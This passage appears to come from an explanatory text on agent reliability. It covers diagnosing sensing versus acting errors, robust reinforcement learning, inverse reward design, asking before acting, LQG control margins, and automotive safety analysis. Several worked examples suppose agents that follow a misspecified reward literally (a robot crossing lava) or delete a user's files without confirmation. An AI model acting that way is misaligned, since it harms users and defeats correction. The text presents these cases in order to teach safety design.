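An agent that keeps picking up the wrong object may be unable to see how the objects differ, or it may see the difference and still act badly. It needs a better sensor in the first case and more training or a steadier hand in the second. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, developed a method that uses a record of the agent's actions to distinguish these cases. It estimates which features of the situation the agent cannot observe (its blind spots) and how often the agent departs at random from the best action given what it does observe (its execution noise).

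Errors in sensing and errors in acting leave different patterns. Suppose an agent should pick up green objects and leave red ones, and it meets ten of each. It picks up nine green and nine red. A colour-blind agent that sees everything as green and fails to pick up an object 10% of the time is about 1,600 times as likely to produce this record as an agent that sees colour but acts wrongly half the time. If the agent instead picks up six of each, even a colour-blind agent with the failure rate that best fits the record is only 1.5 times as likely to produce it, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart.

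Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated colour-blind agent that acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 recorded actions, the method assigned a probability of 70% to the right blind spot but overestimated the noise at 40%. In a second test, people prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their actions were errors, and fewer than a third of these errors involved the salt or sugar. The method found exactly the right set of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

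The method needs an observer who sees the true state and knows the best action. Its "noise" also covers several faults, including slips, lack of practice and a misunderstanding of the task. The method can therefore show that a new sensor would help, but if one would not, the developer still has to find out whether the fault lies in acting, learning or the choice of objective.

### Training against disturbances

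Designers can also prepare an agent for faults in advance. Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. If *J*(*p*, *d*) is the expected total reward of policy *p* under disturbance *d*, the aim is

max over *p* of [ min over *d* of *J*(*p*, *d*) ].

The disturbance can enter in four places:

| Uncertain part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Observation | *a* = *p*(*o*), for any reading *o* in a set *B*(*s*) |
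| Action | *a′* = (1 − *α*)*a* + *αb*, for any action *b* |
| Dynamics | next state ~ *f*(*s*, *a*), for any *f* in a set *F* |
| Reward | *J* = expected sum of *r*(*s*, *a*), for any *r* in a set *G* |

*B*(*s*) contains the readings a sensor might give in state *s*. In the second row, an imagined opponent picks *b*, and *α* sets how much of the executed action the opponent controls. The dynamics *f* determine how the world responds to an action.

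*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines the problem for observations, where the policy acts on a false reading but the world continues from the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this with uncertain dynamics, where the agent sees correctly but the world responds in an unexpected way. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines the problem for actions. In one version, an opponent's action is mixed into the agent's, which suits a motor that is always slightly off. In another, which *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) develops further, the opponent has a fixed probability of replacing the whole action, which suits a command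 that sometimes fails completely.

Preparing for the worst case can lower average performance. Suppose a fast gait earns a robot 10 points on dry ground and 2 on ice, while a careful gait earns 7 and 6. The robust choice is the careful gait, because its worst result is 6 instead of 2. But if there is ice on only one day in 20, the fast gait averages 9.6 points and the careful one 6.95. The designers therefore have to choose a set of disturbances that is large enough to include the real dangers but not so large that it makes the agent too cautious.

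### What happens when each part is disturbed

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb the observations, actions, rewards and environment separately. One task uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tabulate its results for PPO, a standard learning method that makes no special provision for disturbances. Without noise the runner scored 5,751. With random noise of two sizes (standard deviations), it scored:

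| Where the noise was | Noise of 0.10 | Noise of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, after training | 901 (84% lower) | 616 (89% lower) |
| Actions, after training | 3,790 (34% lower) | 3,072 (47% lower) |
| Rewards, during training only | 6,812 (18% higher) | 6,351 (10% higher) |

The runner coped much better with noisy actions than with noisy observations. Earlier experiments in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) showed the same pattern, and agents also coped worse with disturbed dynamics than with disturbed actions. But Wibowo and colleagues point out that the same noise level can disturb one signal more than another. An error of 0.1 is large for a reading that normally varies by 0.2 and small for one that varies by 10. The results therefore don't show that sensors matter more than motors in general.

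The reward result needs the most cautious interpretation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, explains that a changed reward poses no robustness problem once the agent is in use, because the agent needs the reward only for training. Gu and colleagues accordingly added noise to the reward during training and tested the finished policies without it. They generally used three training runs for single-agent tasks, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

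The noise also averaged zero, so over many trials it did not change how the behaviours ranked. A wrong objective does change the ranking, so an agent can pass a test with noisy rewards and still be highly vulnerable to a wrong objective.

Training against disturbances helps. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones under 220 disturbances. On a scale that sets two reference scores for each task at 0 and 100, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew.

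A method's label did not reliably show what it was good at. One method designed for disturbed observations also did best under disturbed actions. In results that Wibowo and colleagues collected from robot-hand tasks, one method lost 30% of its performance under large colour changes and 81% under large camera movements. Another lost 64% and 43% respectively. Testing an agent against the disturbances it will meet is safer than choosing one because it is labelled "robust".

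Making an agent more robust also does not add a term that is missing from its objective. Chen and colleagues had a simulated arm open a drawer using two methods, which performed equally well, at 99.6%. The first method, which trains with randomly varied physics, exceeded a limit on joint strain in every test. The second, which includes the strain in its objective, stayed within the limit 84% of the time.

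### The stated reward as evidence

Engineers can check a thermometer against a better one, but they usually have no better copy of the objective to check *R* against. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat *R* as evidence of what its designer wanted. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence about those situations but poor evidence about others.

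They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

probability of *R* given *U* ∝ exp(*β* × *V*(*R*, *U*)).

*V*(*R*, *U*) measures how well the behaviour that *R* produces in training achieves the intended objective *U*, and *β* measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible *U*.

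For example, a robot has to cross a garden, either over the grass or by a dirt path that loses 1 point for the extra time. Crossing the grass loses 3 points if the designer cares about the grass and no points otherwise. The designer writes a reward that penalises grass, which makes the robot take the path. With *β* = 2, a designer who cares about the grass would choose this reward over one without the penalty 98% of the time, and a designer who doesn't care would choose it 12% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds that the grass matters, this reward raises the probability to 89%.

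The reward contains no penalty for lava because the designer didn't expect the robot to encounter lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava to save time. But the training garden had no lava, so a penalty would have made no difference there, and the lack of one is not evidence that lava is harmless. A robot that starts out 10% sure that lava is dangerous should still be 10% sure after seeing the reward.

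The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose crossing the lava gains 2 points if it is harmless and loses 10 if it is dangerous. The average gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so a robot that maximises the average will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of plausible rewards and pick the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava. This applies robust reinforcement learning to rewards, with the set *G* based on what the designer had a chance to consider.

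In simulated grid worlds, this approach reliably avoided the lava when the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. It did much worse, and the literal robot also did worse, when a classifier first had to sort the terrain into the types the designer knew about. The classifier had no category for lava, so it could label lava as the target. A remedy for the objective therefore depends on what the agent can perceive.

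The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also works only if the rewards the robot considers include the intended objective or something close to it. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that it doesn't scale to large, complex settings.

### Asking first

An agent that is unsure what people want can ask them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be more useful than caution alone, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds them to their method. The more general idea is an assistance game, which four of the same researchers introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and an agent both score points according to *U*, but only the person knows *U*. The agent therefore gains by learning about *U* and by accepting corrections.

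Suppose a file assistant is about to delete a folder of old drafts and is 95% sure that the user wants it gone. Deleting the folder gains 10 points if the assistant is right and loses 100 if the user still needs the drafts. Asking first loses 1 point for the user's time.

| Choice | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Leave the folder | 0 |
| Delete it at once | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 |
| Ask, and delete it only if the user agrees | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 |

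The agent asks even though it is nearly certain, because the answer prevents a harmful mistake. An agent whose only objective is to free disk space would have no reason to ask. Above 99% certainty, the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the loss from asking, so the first agent deletes the folder without asking.

The main objection is that the agent's model of the person can be wrong. The table assumes that users read the question. If they always click "yes" out of habit, asking earns only 3.5 points, less than deleting at once. The agent may also take each careless "yes" as evidence that users want their old drafts gone. Once it is more than 99% sure, it deletes without asking, and even a user who would have read the question loses the drafts.

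Inverse reward design has a similar weakness. It assumes that designers make mistakes at random, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that real designers may be systematically biased. If every designer forgets the same thing, a model that assumes random mistakes will infer the wrong objective from their rewards.

It is still worth making an agent uncertain about its objective, since an agent that is certain of a wrong objective has no reason to accept correction. But this works only as well as the agent's model of people, which the designers also have to get right. People are likely to answer more carefully if the agent asks a few questions about important actions than if it asks constantly.

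### Can parts be repaired one at a time?

It would be convenient if one team could repair the sensing while another repaired the policy. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, designing the two separately gives the best possible result. The state *s* changes according to

d*s*/d*t* = *As* + *Ba* + *w*, with observation *o* = *Cs* + *v*,

where *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed matrices and *w* and *v* are random noise with a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution. The cost is quadratic, so an error twice as large costs four times as much.

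One team designs the best estimator of the state from the observations, called a Kalman filter, without considering the costs, while another designs the best rule for choosing actions when the state is known exactly, ignoring the noise. Feeding the estimate into the rule gives the best controller for the whole problem, a result called the separation principle.

A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is designed on the assumption that the model of the system is exactly right. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978), by the control theorist John Doyle, showed that such controllers have no guaranteed tolerance for error in the model. Even a very small error can make some of them unstable, meaning that deviations grow instead of dying out.

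Doyle's example has one sensor, one actuator and a state made up of two numbers. Let *q* be the weight the designers put on accuracy compared with effort, and let the disturbances be *q* times as strong as the sensor noise. The table shows how far the actuator's strength can depart from the model before the system becomes unstable:

| *q* | State known exactly: too weak by | State known exactly: too strong by | State estimated: too weak by | State estimated: too strong by |
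|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | No limit | 8% | 4% |
| 60 | 80% | No limit | 7% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | No limit | 1% | 0.01% |

With *q* = 60, an actuator that is 2% too strong makes the combined system unstable, although the same control rule would keep the system stable however much too strong the actuator was, if it were given the exact state. The estimator predicts the state partly from the commands sent to the actuator. When the actuator acts more strongly than commanded, the prediction is wrong, and the controller responds to an error that exists only in the estimate.

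*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses Doyle's example to show that reinforcement learning from partial observations can also produce policies with very little tolerance for error. It proposes adding random disturbances to the system's input during training, which trades some performance for more tolerance.

Chen and colleagues' tests also show the danger of considering one fault at a time. When they disturbed several parts at once, the strongest robust method of each of two types did worse than under any single disturbance and fell below half of its undisturbed score. Separate teams can still do most of the design work, but they need to test the assembled system with small faults in several parts at the same time.

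### How engineers divide the work

The car industry has separate safety standards for parts that break and for parts that work as designed but aren't good enough. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including its software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where they could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent them. The rating determines how strict the development and testing must be.

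ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, because the system's abilities or its specification are inadequate. It applies to a working camera that can't see through fog, whereas a camera that freezes on one image has malfunctioned and falls under ISO 26262. The Tempe crash falls mostly under ISO 21448, since the sensors and brakes worked and the software followed its rules. A specification can also omit something the designers should have wanted, so ISO 21448 can cover faults in the objective as well as in the policy. The hardest part of applying it is finding dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, which engineers look for in simulations and road tests.

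Neither category fits a hazard that results from several reasonable decisions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the whole control loop, including the people in it. The analysts proceed in four steps:

1. They list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control loop, showing who or what can give each command and what information comes back.
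3. They work out how each command could be dangerous.
4. They look for ways the loop could produce each dangerous command.

The third step considers four possibilities, shown here for a self-driving car's brakes:

| How the command could be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | The car brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the car behind hits it |
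| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes a second too late |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in its path |

The causes in the fourth step can lie at any of the four failure points. The car may brake too late because of a slow sensor, a weak actuator, a bad prediction or an objective that puts too much weight on a smooth ride. The diagram for Uber's test car would have shown that the software relied on the operator during the one-second wait but sent no alert when the wait began. Someone checking only for broken parts would have had no reason to look for the missing alert.

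STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and it can miss a danger if the analysts leave something out of the diagram. It therefore works best alongside the two standards, which give each team more specific work to do.

### Limiting harm from any fault

Some measures reduce harm even when nobody knows which part will fail. The simplest is to limit what the agent can do. Suppose a mechanical stop keeps the heater's output between 8 and 12 units. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room stays between 16 and 24 degrees, even if the thermometer is broken, the policy is bad or the designers rewarded a low fuel bill. The stop has to act on the heat itself, because a limit on the commands would not help if the valve delivered a different amount.

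The limit also restricts a heater that works properly. When it is −10 outside, the room needs 15 units to reach 20 degrees, but the limit allows only 12, so the room reaches only 14. Designers could raise the limit for cold days, but if the heater reads the outdoor temperature from its own faulty sensor, it may raise the limit at the wrong time.

Reversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish harm that an agent or someone else can reverse, such as marks on a wall, from harm that nobody can reverse, such as a broken vase. They also note that an agent may observe a scratch it has made without recognising it as undesirable. An agent with the wrong objective may therefore never undo its own damage, so a person needs records to find the damage and a means to reverse it. People also need to find errors quickly, because an agent that makes 100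 small errors a day leaves 1,000 to reverse if nobody notices for ten days.

Handing control to a person works only if the person has enough time to respond. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 100 metres while its driver takes five seconds to look up and understand the situation, so it must detect the problem at least that far ahead. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe cars that swerved repeatedly while trying to find their lane but rarely prompted the driver to take control.

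An agent will not hand over control if it fails to detect its own fault, for example when all of its sensors share an error or its objective is wrong. People therefore also need a way to take over without being asked, such as the control column that pilots can now use to overcome MCAS. If the agent requests help and nobody responds, it needs a safe action it can take alone. For a car this usually means slowing down and stopping, though after a collision it may mean staying still.
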